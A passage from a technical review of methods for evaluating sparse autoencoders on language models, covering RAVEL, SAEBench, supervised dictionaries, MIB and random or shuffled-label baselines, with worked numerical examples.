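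Steering is also an easier test to pass than ablation. Karvonen and colleagues point out that steering a few important latents can change a model's behaviour even when the concept is distributed over many. If an SAE has separate latents for consumer prices, hyperinflation and central banks, turning up one of them may be enough to make the model talk about inflation, but removing the concept would require ablating all three.

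An ablation that leaves the output unchanged does not prove that the model ignores the latent, because some models have backup components that take over when researchers disable the usual ones.

### RAVEL: changing a city's continent but not its language

Huang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *RAVEL*, turned the requirement of an intended change without side effects into a score. They used entities with several known attributes, such as cities with a continent, a country and a language. Take Paris as the entity and suppose that a researcher has a candidate feature for its continent. The feature can be one latent, a group of latents or a set of directions. The test goes as follows:

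1. Run the model on "Tokyo is a large city" and record the feature's value at the last token of "Tokyo".
2. Run the model on "Paris is in the continent of", overwrite the feature at "Paris" with the value from Tokyo, and check whether the answer changes from "Europe" to "Asia".
3. Run the model on "People in Paris speak", make the same change, and check whether the answer is still "French".

The cause score is the share of prompts about the target attribute on which the answer switches to the other city's value. The isolation score is the share of prompts about another attribute on which the answer stays the same, averaged over all the other attributes. The combined score is

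$$\text{Disentangle} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{Cause} + \text{Iso})$$

If the continent switches on 80% of prompts and the language survives on 70%, the combined score is 0.75.

An intervention that does nothing gets a combined score of 0.5, the average of a cause score of 0 and an isolation score of 1, if the model answers every prompt correctly beforehand and the two cities differ in the target attribute. Overwriting the entire activation also scores at most 0.5. A combined score near 0.5 is therefore uninformative unless researchers also report the cause and isolation scores.

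Huang and colleagues tested Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta, with an SAE of 16,384 latents. They compared it with a linear probe, with a selection of neurons, and with distributed alignment search (DAS). DAS learns a small set of directions by training on the interventions themselves: it adjusts the directions until swapping the activation's content along them gives the other city's answer. A multi-task version also trains for isolation. These are the combined scores, in per cent:

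| Feature | New entities | New prompt wordings |
|---|---|---|
| Whole activation | 40.5 | 39.5 |
| SAE latents | 48.6 | 46.8 |
| Linear probe | 48.8 | 50.9 |
| Selected neurons | 52.2 | 49.8 |
| DAS | 56.5 | 57.3 |
| Multi-task DAS | 60.1 | 65.6 |

The SAE does poorly, but two choices in the comparison put it at a disadvantage. Huang and colleagues inserted the SAE's reconstruction into the model, so its reconstruction error could spoil answers unrelated to the edit. They also chose its latents with a linear classifier that predicted the attribute, whereas they chose neurons and DAS directions by the effect of interventions. The SAE's score therefore partly depends on how well prediction identifies latents for editing.

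In their version of the test for SAEBench, Karvonen and colleagues instead trained a mask that selects latents for their cause and isolation scores together. For comparison, they also trained directions and a mask jointly, and reached a combined score of 0.87 on Gemma 2 2B, which gives an idea of what is achievable.

Some attributes may be impossible to separate in the model itself. Huang and colleagues found it hard to separate a city's country from its language, or its latitude from its longitude, with any of the five supervised methods they tried, but they could separate language from continent. Separation also depends on the layer. For the country feature that multi-task DAS found, isolation rose from 0.5 at layer 8 to 0.8 at layer 16. An SAE on layer 8 could therefore have a low isolation score because the model has not yet separated the attributes, rather than because the SAE failed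 to find them.

### Supervised dictionaries as a standard of comparison

In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2025) dealt with this ambiguity by first building a dictionary from known concepts. If such a dictionary can steer the model but an SAE cannot, the SAE is probably at fault.

Makelov and colleagues used the indirect-object task, in which GPT-2 small reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". They described each prompt by three attributes: the indirect object (Mary), the subject (John, the repeated name), and the position (which of the two names comes first). They took these attributes from the work of Kevin Wang and colleagues, who in 2022 had traced the computation through 26 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens.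 Some heads detect the repeated name and its position, others pass on a signal to ignore it, and "name movers" copy the remaining name to the output.

The supervised dictionary has one vector for each value of each attribute. To compute the vector for Mary as indirect object at some point in the model, Makelov and colleagues averaged the activation $a$ over all prompts where Mary is the indirect object and subtracted the average over all prompts:

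$$u_{\text{IO=Mary}} = \mathbb{E}[a \mid \text{IO=Mary}] - \mathbb{E}[a]$$

For example, if the averages were (5, 1) and (2, 1), the vector for Mary would be (3, 0). The dictionary then reconstructs an activation as the overall average plus three vectors, one for each attribute:

$$\hat{a} = \mathbb{E}[a] + u_{\text{IO}} + u_{\text{S}} + u_{\text{Pos}}$$

If no linear probe can detect an attribute, its vectors shrink to zero as the number of prompts grows, so the method does not produce spurious features for it. But simple averages work well only if the attributes vary independently, as they do in this task. Inflation and interest rates, for example, tend to occur together, so the average over inflation texts would include part of the interest-rate direction. Makelov and colleagues recommend fitting all the vectors jointly by least squares in such cases.

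They applied three tests to the supervised dictionary, and then to SAEs.

**Approximation.** They replaced the activations at a stage of the computation with the dictionary's reconstructions and measured how much of the model's preference for the right name remained. Normally, the right name's log-probability is about 3.3 higher than the wrong one's, making it about 27 times as likely. They also removed the reconstruction, keeping only the average and the reconstruction error. If the dictionary has captured everything relevant, the error contains nothing useful, so performance should fall as far as it does with the average alone.

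**Control.** To change the indirect object from John to Mary, the edit subtracted John's vector and added Mary's. It succeeded if the model made the same prediction as with the real activation from a prompt with Mary in John's place.

The interpretability test used the F1 score between the prompts on which a latent fires and the prompts with a given attribute value. The supervised vectors pass this test by definition, so they were instead tested for how they interact inside attention heads. Most interactions were close to zero, and the exceptions largely matched the account by Wang and colleagues.

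The supervised dictionary did well on all three, but only with suitable attributes. When Makelov and colleagues instead described the prompts by the first, second and third names, the dictionary approximated the model's behaviour badly. This description contains the same information and looks just as natural. If they had tested an SAE for latents matching this description, a failure would have reflected a poor hypothesis.

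### How the SAEs compared

An SAE's latents are not labelled, so Makelov and colleagues needed a way to choose which ones to edit. To keep the comparison with supervised edits fair, they limited each edit to removing one latent from the original activation and adding one from the target activation, the same number of changes as in a supervised edit. In one version, they picked the latents that brought the activation closest to the target activation. In the other, they picked the latents with the highest F1 scores for the two attribute values.

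They also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed, because an edit could succeed without isolating the attribute it targets. An SAE with about 100,000 latents could have one for every combination of indirect object, subject and position. Swapping a single latent would then make any edit perfectly, but it would replace all three attributes at once.

The results depended heavily on how the SAEs were trained. Ordinary ReLU SAEs trained on activations from the task's own prompts passed the approximation test but were much worse than the supervised dictionary at control. TopK SAEs came close to the supervised dictionary at control, as did Gated SAEs, which compute separately whether a latent is active and how strongly. The TopK SAEs had exactly three active latents per activation, matching the three attributes. ReLU SAEs trained on general web text did worse on approximation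 and worse still on control.

The favourable result therefore comes from SAEs that were trained on only one kind of sentence and whose L0 matched a known answer. A smaller experiment suggests that a better design alone is not enough. Makelov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs for a small language model, using the same children's stories the model had been trained on, then tested prompts about a child who loves an animal and a sport. The supervised vectors could change the animal while leaving the sport mostly intact. With these vectors, the model ranked the new animal first among six on 73% of prompts, compared with 77% when the researchers patched in real activations. Swapping two to eight SAE latents did not achieve the full effect.

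These experiments also bear on whether latents that predict a feature well are effective for changing the model's behaviour. Choosing latents by F1 worked somewhat less well than choosing them by their closeness to the target. In another experiment, Makelov and colleagues patched only latents above a certain F1 at the outputs of the name movers. Patching those above 0.6 was largely enough to make the model predict the other prompt's name, but the effect fell considerably when they raised the threshold to 0.7 or 0.8, so the latents with middling F1 evidently contributed to it.

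One explanation is that the SAEs did not have one latent per name. Makelov and colleagues thought their latents most resembled a scheme in which each latent covers a small group of names and the groups overlap. Suppose one latent fires for Mary or Anna and another for Mary or Kate, with all names equally common. Each has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5 for Mary, so its F1 is only 0.67. But only Mary activates both, and swapping both could edit the name. This SAE would do worse on a test for single matching latents than on a test of control that allows slightly more latents to be changed.

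### Feature occlusion and over-splitting

In one name-mover head, Makelov and colleagues found that the SAEs missed a concept the model was using. The head's activations represent both the indirect object and the subject, and ablating either changes the model's preference by about the same amount. But the SAEs had latents with an F1 of at least 0.5 for up to 85% of the indirect objects and at most about 10% of the subjects. This held over a wide range of dictionary sizes, up to 8,192 latents, although the supervised dictionary needed only about 500 vectors.

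They call this feature occlusion and suspect that differences in vector length cause it. The vectors for indirect objects were slightly longer than those for subjects. As they used the supervised dictionary to shrink the indirect-object part of the activations further, SAEs trained on the result found more of the subjects. Artificial data with the same difference in length reproduced the effect when a match required an F1 of 0.9, though less clearly at lower thresholds.

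Occlusion differs from rarity because it can affect common features. Every prompt has a subject and an indirect object, so the two are equally common. Similarly, a concept such as inflation could be common and important to the model's answers but lack a latent because the activation represents something else, such as the country, more strongly.

The same head showed the opposite problem with position, which has just two values. The SAEs often divided it among ten or more latents, each active on a small set of prompts. These sets had no clear meaning, whereas ordinary feature splitting gives narrower concepts that a person can name. Random variation in training does not fully explain this over-splitting, since SAEs trained from different starting points or on different data divided position in similar ways more often than expected by chance.

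To see why training might favour this, Makelov and colleagues built data from two overlapping clouds of points in 100 dimensions. The natural SAE for this data has one latent for each cloud. They showed that a less interpretable SAE, with 1,000 suitably scaled random latents, reached a lower training loss even with unlimited data.

### Two tests that intervene on a probe

Running a language model for every edit is slow, and building a supervised dictionary for each task takes a lot of work. Karvonen and colleagues added two tests to SAEBench that take less time and work. Both ablate latents and measure the effect on a probe.

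Spurious correlation removal starts with a deliberately biased classifier. In one of their datasets, the texts are short biographies, and the training set contains only male professors and female nurses. A probe trained to tell professors from nurses therefore also learns to rely on gender. The procedure is:

1. Train a second probe to predict gender, and use it to find the latents that contribute most to gender.
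2. Set those latents to zero in the input to the biased probe.
3. Measure the biased probe's accuracy on a balanced set that includes female professors and male nurses.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the ablation achieves:

$$\frac{A_{\text{ablated}} - A_{\text{biased}}}{A_{\text{unbiased}} - A_{\text{biased}}}$$

Here $A_{\text{unbiased}}$ is the accuracy of a probe trained on profession without the bias. If the biased probe gets 60% of the balanced set right, the ablation raises this to 81%, and the unbiased probe gets 95%, the score is 21/35, or 0.6. A high score requires latents that capture most of the information the probe used about gender and little of what it used about profession.

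Targeted probe perturbation does not need a biased dataset. Researchers train one probe per class, find the most relevant latents for each class, ablate one class's latents at a time, and see which probes get worse. Here is an invented example with two professions:

| | Accuracy of dentist probe | Accuracy of architect probe |
|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 95% | 94% |
| Ablate dentist latents | 70% | 92% |
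| Ablate architect latents | 94% | 71% |

Ablation lowers the accuracy of a profession's own probe by 24 points on average and that of the other probe by 1.5 points. The score is the difference, 22.5 points or 0.225. (Karvonen and colleagues print the formula with the opposite sign, although they treat higher scores as better.) If the two professions shared their latents, both probes would lose the same amount of accuracy and the score would be zero.

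Karvonen and colleagues ablate 20 latents at a time in their main results. A good score therefore shows that a concept is confined to a fairly small group of latents, which is a much weaker result than finding a single latent for it.

More importantly, neither test runs the language model after the ablation. Both show only that a probe trained by the researchers depends on certain latents. The latent in the earlier example, which tracks a copy of inflation that the model doesn't use, could do well on both. Karvonen and colleagues found higher targeted-perturbation scores for SAEs trained on a Pythia model with random weights than for SAEs trained on the finished model. They caution that the scores are hard to compare because probes on the random model are less accurate to begin with. But a random model hasn't learned to use gender or profession, so a high score cannot be evidence that a model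 uses them.

### Whether prediction and intervention agree

SAEBench applies both kinds of test to the same SAEs, and the results agree only in part. On Gemma 2 2B, the Matryoshka SAEs, which did very well on one-latent probing, also did best on RAVEL and spurious correlation removal at commonly used values of L0. But the best one-latent probing scores came from ReLU SAEs with about 65,000 latents and an L0 above 200. ReLU SAEs did worse than every other design on RAVEL and both ablation tests, so choosing an SAE by its probing score could have meant choosing the worst design for intervening.

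The probing scores lie in a narrow range, so small changes in score could alter a ranking based on them. The intervention tests also give conflicting results. SAEs with an L0 above 400 did better on RAVEL and targeted perturbation but not on spurious correlation removal, even though that test is built much like targeted perturbation. Some of these differences may come from the tests rather than the SAEs.

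*MIB* compares SAEs with other methods by testing how changing the features they find affects the language model. In its causal-variable track, researchers start with a simple description of how a task could be solved, including an intermediate variable. In a multiple-choice question, for instance, the variable could be the position of the right answer. If the right answer is fourth in one prompt and second in another, patching the feature for this variable from the second prompt into the first should change the model's answer from D to B. A feature scores well if changing it in the model has the same effect as changing the variable in the description.

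The track covers name completion, arithmetic, multiple-choice questions, school science questions and RAVEL, on models from GPT-2 small to Llama 3.1 8B. Mueller and colleagues found that DAS did best, and that SAE latents did no better than neurons (their term for the individual numbers in the activation). This is a serious result against SAEs, because SAEs were supposed to improve on neurons. In the probing tests, however, both Gao and colleagues and Karvonen and colleagues found that latents predicted labelled concepts much better than individual channels of the residual stream did.

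A gap between DAS and SAEs is unsurprising, because DAS has the large advantage of training on examples of the effect that the test measures, while SAEs are not trained for the task. The tie between SAEs and neurons counts more against SAEs, because neurons are not trained for the task either.

Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* that one team in a follow-up competition made significant gains over the earlier methods by using low-dimensional and nonlinear projections. This might mean that some variables are not stored along straight directions, in which case no single latent could match them. But a flexible projection trained to produce a given effect may also create a variable that the model does not have. Bricken and colleagues kept the SAE encoder weak to avoid a similar problem.

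### The choice of concept and effect

Intervention tests still depend on what the researcher expects the model to do. The test with Norland's central bank assumes that a model that represents inflation uses that representation to predict interest rates. A model might instead use its inflation latent mainly to predict complaints about wages and rents. Ablating the latent would then leave the model's prediction of "raise" unchanged, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that the latent has no effect.

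Deciding which answers should stay the same is just as difficult. High inflation tends to weaken a currency, so if patching the inflation latent also changes the model's answer about Norland's exchange rate, the change could be an unwanted side effect or a sensible inference from the new information. Under a RAVEL-style isolation score, the change would count as an error if the researcher had listed the exchange rate as a separate attribute.

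The choice of second prompt in a patching experiment affects what the experiment tests. Mueller and colleagues give an example from the indirect-object task. If the second prompt replaces a name with a random one, the task becomes choosing the right name over a random name rather than working out who received the book.

Makelov and colleagues name the imposed attributes as a central limitation of their method. They reduced the problem by taking attributes from a detailed study of how GPT-2 small does the task, and by checking that a supervised dictionary based on them could control the model. Researchers studying an inflation feature could at least do a similar check by building a supervised vector from labelled texts and testing whether it changes "raise" to "cut" without also changing "fish" to "timber". If the vector fails, the expected effect may be wrong, and an SAE latent's failure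 on the same test would not necessarily show that it missed the feature.

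## What a recovery score has to beat

A search through a dictionary always returns a best latent, even for a concept that the language model does not represent. That latent's score means little until researchers compare it with what the same search would score by chance, what a partly random SAE would score, and what a probe could score using the whole activation.

### The best of a million random latents

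Suppose an SAE has a million latents, and each one fires on a text or stays silent at random, like a fair coin, whatever the text is about. The test set has $m$ texts, half of them positive, and a firing counts as a prediction that the concept is present. Each latent is then right about each text with probability ½. Its accuracy is 50% on average, with a standard deviation of

$$\frac{1}{2\sqrt{m}}$$

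or 5 percentage points for 100 texts and about 1.6 for 1,000.

The accuracies follow roughly a bell curve around 50%. The highest of a million independent draws from such a curve typically lies about 4.8 standard deviations above the average, so the best latent has an accuracy of about

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{4.8}{2\sqrt{m}}$$

Even if none of a million latents has anything to do with the concept, the best of them reaches 74% accuracy on 100 texts and 58% on 1,000 by chance. The number of texts matters much more than the number of latents. With 16 million latents, the best accuracy on 100 texts would rise only to about 76%, whereas with a million latents and 10,000 texts it would fall to about 52%.

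Luck lowers probe loss in the same way. A latent that classifies 74 of 100 balanced texts correctly has a loss of about 0.57, which would beat the average of 0.600 for the channels of GPT-4's residual stream. With 1,000 texts, the best loss from luck would be about 0.68, close to the chance level of 0.693. Luck also favours latents in comparisons with channels. A search through an SAE with 32,768 latents has about 43 times as many chances to find a lucky match as a search through the 768 channels of GPT-2 small.

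Real latents differ from coins in ways that can lower or raise the best score. Many latents are correlated, so a million of them amount to fewer independent attempts. Most also fire rarely, and if each fired at random on 1% of texts instead of half, the best of a million would reach only about 56% on 100 texts. But real latents respond to properties of the text, such as its tone or source, which may differ between positives and negatives for reasons unrelated to the concept. A latent can therefore score much higher than the coins without matching the concept.

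### Choosing on one set of texts and scoring on another

The usual protection against lucky matches is to choose the latent on one set of texts and score it on another. A latent that is no better than a coin flip but got 74% on the first 100 texts would be expected to get 50% on the next 100. Since Gao and colleagues mention no second set for probe loss, their scores may overstate how well an SAE recovers features, by an amount that depends on the size of each dataset.

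Scoring the chosen latent on fresh texts removes the bias from picking the best of many, but the search may still pick the wrong latent. Suppose one latent tracks the concept with a true accuracy of 65%, and a million others guess at random. On 100 texts, the luckiest of the others gets about 74%, and the real latent has only about a 4% chance of reaching that. The search will therefore usually choose a random guesser, which will score near 50% on the second set, and the researchers would conclude that the SAE lacks the concept. With 1,000 texts for choosing, the luckiest guesser gets only about 58%, so the real latent would almost always be chosen. The set used to choose a latent therefore has to be large too, especially for a large dictionary.

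### Shuffled labels and control tasks

Researchers can also measure how well a method does on meaningless labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019) introduced this idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, using probes on ELMo, an early language model. In one task, a probe predicted a word's part of speech from the word's activation, choosing among 45 tags. In the matching control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which stayed the same in every sentence. Linguistic knowledge doesn't help predict these tags, so a probe can learn them only by memorising words. They called the difference between the probe's accuracy on the real task and on the control task its selectivity.

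A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, for a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5. The network's accuracy was therefore much weaker evidence about ELMo, because it did almost as well on the control task. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but they were more selective on the second (31.4 points against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have done better only because its activations make the word easier to identify.

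A one-latent probe has only two adjustable numbers, so it can memorise very little. Most of a recovery test's capacity to fit noise comes from the search through the dictionary. A control should therefore repeat the whole search many times, each time shuffling the labels, fitting a probe to every latent and keeping the best one. The resulting scores show how well the search does when the labels are unrelated to the latents. Unlike the calculation with coins, these scores reflect how often the real latents fire and how strongly they are correlated with one another.

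A plain shuffle is a weak baseline because it also breaks the link between the labels and any irrelevant property correlated with them. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem. Its probes predict whether patching in a state from a model's written reasoning will succeed. States from earlier in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising a state's position. One control shuffles the labels only among states at the same position, which leaves position as useful as before. All 50 probes in the paper's main results still did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones.

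The same method would work for an inflation test in which newspapers supplied most of the positives but few of the negatives. If researchers shuffled the labels within each source, a latent for journalistic prose would score as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions control tasks' assumption that an activation cannot contain the answer to a random task. If each word has a fixed random tag, an activation that identifies the word also determines the tag. The paper's probe, which works by prompting the model, scored 74.48% on a part-of-speech control task. That score would suggest the probe is unselective, but other tests in the paper suggested the opposite. The objection is weaker for a single latent, which would have to fire on an arbitrary half of the vocabulary to solve such a task. If one in a million latents comes close, the more likely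 explanation is luck from searching so many.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Shuffled labels test the search but not the training of the SAE. To test whether training matters, Korznikov and colleagues built SAEs in which one component was random and could not learn freely. They compared these with ordinary SAEs that had the same number of latents and saw the same text. The three baselines were:

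- **Frozen decoder.** The latents' directions are random and stay fixed, while the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- **Soft-frozen decoder.** The directions start at random and can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.
- **Frozen encoder.** The templates that determine each latent's score are random and stay fixed, while the firing thresholds and the decoder learn.

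These results are averages over three training runs for SAEs with 73,728 latents on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The SAEs use BatchTopK, which applies the TopK limit to a whole batch of tokens instead of to each token separately, and their L0 is 160. The first column gives the share of the activations' variance that the SAE reconstructs.

| SAE | Variance explained | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | RAVEL |
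|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues' baselines came uncomfortably close to trained SAEs, but their conclusion that the baselines match trained SAEs is too strong. They cite baseline scores of 0.69 against 0.72 for trained SAEs on probing, and 0.73 against 0.72 on RAVEL. The 0.69 comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline matched the trained SAE on both tests in this setting. Across two designs, three layers in two models and several ways of drawing the random vectors, the trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on one-latent probing and in 20 of 30 on RAVEL.

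The frozen-decoder baseline is also a weaker test of probing than its name suggests, because its encoder is trained and a one-latent probe never uses the decoder. The baseline's score of 0.692 shows that latents can be useful without learned decoder directions, but not that a random latent can track sentiment or French.

The frozen encoder is a better baseline for probing because its directions are random. It scored 0.638 on layer 12, compared with 0.721 for the trained SAE. The scores were 0.722 and 0.806 on layer 19, and 0.713 and 0.766 on layer 16 of Llama 3 8B. Since guessing gives 0.5, the random directions achieved between 62% and 80% of the trained SAE's advantage over chance. Training helped, but a large set of random directions was enough to produce most of the apparent recovery in these scores. Korznikov and colleagues similarly conclude that dictionary size alone can inflate probing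 scores.

The soft-frozen decoder is less random than it looks. Let $r$ be the random starting direction and $f$ a feature at right angles to it, both of length 1. Training can move the latent to

$$0.8\,r + 0.6\,f$$

which keeps the required similarity of 0.8 with $r$ but now has a similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that an arbitrary feature has essentially no chance of lying within 0.8 of any starting direction. That rules out close alignment with the feature, but a latent could still move a long way towards it. They also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which reduces the possible similarity in this example to 0.31. The score on RAVEL fell from 0.728 to 0.681 and the one-latent score from 0.659 to 0.637. So even strict limits left the baseline fairly competitive.

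On RAVEL, the trained SAEs for layer 19 of Gemma 2 2B and for Llama 3 8B scored only 0.51 to 0.53, while an edit that changes nothing scores about 0.5. These SAEs hardly worked, so a tie with them is uninformative. Only the tie on layer 12, at 0.720 against 0.728, is evidence that an SAE doesn't need well-aligned directions to pass the editing test.

Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the metrics rather than of SAEs, and recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* applies the same principle to whether two training runs produce the same latents. With limited training, reconstruction could appear to have converged while the similarity between the two runs' directions was within 1.5% of that of random dictionaries.

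### How large a gap has to be

Even a real advantage over a random baseline can be too small to measure. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran SAEBench's tests five times on one SAE, changing only the random seed of the evaluation. The one-latent probing score averaged 0.722 with a standard deviation of 0.009. Chanin calculates that two SAEs tested once each must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable. The gap between the fully trained SAE and the frozen decoder in the table is only 0.029. Averaging over several runs lowers the threshold but doesn't eliminate the noise.

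Using more datasets helps a great deal. The standard probing test in SAEBench uses five, while a later addition uses 113 and chooses the probe's regularisation strength by cross-validation. For one-latent probes on this larger collection, Chanin found a standard deviation of 0.001 and a reliable difference of 0.004. Repeating the frozen-encoder comparison on these datasets would show much more clearly what training adds.

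Chanin also compared each SAE with less-trained versions of itself by tracking its scores during training. Scores on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation both got worse as training went on when the tests ablated 500 latents, so by these scores a barely trained SAE would look better than a fully trained one. Chanin recommends against using either test to evaluate SAEs, so comparisons of SAE designs on these two tests deserve less weight than comparisons on probing.

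### Sparse autoencoders on untrained language models

A random SAE on a trained language model tests what the SAE has learned. To test whether a latent reflects anything the language model has learned, researchers can train an SAE on a random language model. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) reports this comparison for Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

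They randomised the language models in three ways. One version used Pythia's weights from before training. Another replaced every weight with random noise that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. A third kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start and end of the model) and randomised the rest. As a control, they used the trained model but gave every token a new random vector each time it occurred.

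They then trained TopK SAEs on all the versions and had a language model describe samples of 100 latents. A description scored well if a language model could use it to tell where the latent fired. For the larger models, the random versions scored about as well as the trained one, while the control scored close to chance. Random versions of the smaller models scored relatively low.

Latents from random models tended to fire on one token or a few at every depth, while those from trained models fired on a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. Heap and colleagues suspect that much of the structure in the random models comes from the text. Any given word is absent from most sentences, and multiplying word vectors by random weights need not destroy this sparsity, so an SAE can find latents for individual words even in an untrained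 model.

A commenter on the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE* accepts the results but relays other researchers' argument that they are partly due to the automatic descriptions. Heap and colleagues leave open the possibility that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, and cite chess research in which SAEs extracted considerably more meaningful structure from a trained model than from a random one.

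Heap and colleagues did not test the recovery of named concepts, but their results suggest which concepts could get high recovery scores even in a random model. In such a model, a latent for a common French word could detect French passages quite well, and a latent for the token "inflation" could find half the positives in the inflation test. Passages about rising prices that lack the word would be much harder to detect. A random language model would therefore be a useful baseline for any concept that can be detected from a few characteristic words.

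### Dense probes on 113 datasets

The larger collection of datasets that Chanin found reliable comes from *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025). They expected latents to help where good probes are hard to train, because training a dense probe means finding the right direction in a space with thousands of dimensions, while training a probe on latents would only mean picking a few concepts from a list.

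Most of their results are for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, with Gemma Scope SAEs of up to a million latents. For each dataset, they selected the 16 or 128 latents whose average values differed most between the two classes and trained a logistic regression on them. They used activations from the last token only. They compared this method with ordinary logistic regression, regression on the main directions of variation, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks, all trained on the raw activations.

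They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. To avoid trying many SAEs and reporting whichever did best on the test set, they simulated a researcher who tries several methods, keeps the one that does best on validation data, and applies it to the test data. They judged SAEs by how much this researcher gains from having SAE probes among the options. With plenty of balanced data, the researcher chose an SAE probe on 14 of the 113 datasets and did slightly worse overall as a result.

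The harder settings did not change the outcome:

| Setting | What they varied | Result for SAE probes |
|---|---|---|
| Scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | No meaningful gain |
| Class imbalance | 5% to 95% of examples positive | No meaningful gain |
| Label noise | Up to half of the training labels flipped | No meaningful gain |
| Distribution shift | Test texts altered in eight datasets, for example by translation | Often worse than logistic regression |

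In the last two settings, validation data would be misleading, so they compared a single SAE probe directly with logistic regression.

One failure under distribution shift shows that a latent can get a high recovery score without capturing the hypothesised concept. A latent described as "mentions of living rooms" detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, its AUC fell to 0.64. They then translated the phrase into 15 languages and found that the latent was most active on the English and inactive on the French. The SAE had recovered an English phrase, and the near-perfect score on the original test set could not establish more than that.

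Kantamneni and colleagues also show how a weak baseline can make a method look successful. Trenton Bricken and colleagues had found a slight advantage for SAE probes that took each latent's maximum over all the tokens in a text. When Kantamneni and colleagues tried this on 60 datasets, the share on which SAE probes won rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the dense probes still used only the last token. When the comparison included a dense probe that learned which tokens to attend to, the SAE probes' share fell to 8.7%.

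### Spurious cues and mislabelled texts

Latents can still be useful for examining a dataset. Kantamneni and colleagues found one that separated human from ChatGPT texts with an AUC of 0.82, but it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. The ChatGPT texts were more likely to end in a full stop, and the human texts in a space. Another latent, which fired on strings of numbers, identified headlines from the Obama presidency with an AUC of 0.78. Someone who saw only these scores would have concluded that the SAE had one latent for AI writing and another for the Obama presidency.

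The automatic descriptions can also omit a concept that a latent responds to. The best latent for predicting whether a place is in Italy had an AUC of 0.989, so it probably responded to Italian things, but its description was "names of researchers and scientific authors". Someone who searched the descriptions for Italy would have missed it.

A third case exposed errors in the labels of CoLA, a well-known collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or not. One latent that seemed to fire on ungrammatical sentences had an AUC of only 0.76, but many of the supposedly grammatical sentences on which it fired contained mistakes. Kantamneni and colleagues had three language models judge 1,000 of the sentences, and the majority disagreed with the official label on 25%. On these disputed sentences, the latent agreed with the majority more often than a logistic regression trained on the official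 labels did. Errors that common limit any recovery score, and could lower a latent's score when it correctly classifies a mislabelled sentence.

Dense probes revealed the same problems. Logistic regression also identified mislabelled sentences in CoLA, and when Kantamneni and colleagues ran the dense probe for AI writing over 2.8 million tokens of other text, it was most active on punctuation. Latents have a practical advantage because many already have descriptions and examples on Neuronpedia. A probe on several latents can also show what each one contributes, whereas a dense probe combines everything into one direction.

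### Steering and the results from Google DeepMind

AxBench, which tests steering as well as detection, similarly found that simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which were not competitive at either task. One of the strongest detection methods was to subtract the average activation on negative texts from the average on positive ones and use the result as a direction. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best for steering.

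In March 2025, Lewis Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind published negative results and said they would give SAE research a lower priority. They had tested whether probes on SAE latents would recognise harmful intent in users' requests better than dense probes, especially in kinds of requests absent from the training data. The dense probes did better. This result mattered because the team had produced Gemma Scope and had good reason to want its SAEs to be useful.

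The methods that won these comparisons all had information that the SAE lacked during training. A difference of averages needs labelled texts, and a prompt relies on what the model has learned about the words in it. The comparisons are fair for someone who wants to detect harmful requests, since they can collect examples and don't care where the detector comes from, but they are much less informative about whether the SAE isolated the concept.

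### The best detector or an isolated concept

A recovery test is meant to show whether an SAE isolated a known concept without labels, not whether it provides the best detector of that concept. The SAE's training uses no labels, but the search for the best latent does. Still, choosing one latent from 73,728 takes only about 16 bits of information, whereas a dense probe on Gemma 2 2B fits 2,304 weights to the labels. If one latent detects the concept nearly as well as the dense probe, the SAE's training must have largely found the direction before anyone supplied a label.

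The baselines therefore answer different questions:

| Baseline | What it would mean if the best latent only equalled it |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The search finds equally good matches for arbitrary labels |
| Frozen encoder with as many latents | Training the SAE's templates did not help with this concept |
| Neurons or residual channels | The model's own units isolate the concept just as well |
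| SAE on a random language model | The match may come from the text rather than from anything the model learned |
| Dense probe | The latent is as good a linear detector as the labels can produce |

To show isolation, a latent has to beat the first four baselines. The dense probe is relevant to detection. For isolation it serves as a ceiling, which a latent does not have to reach.

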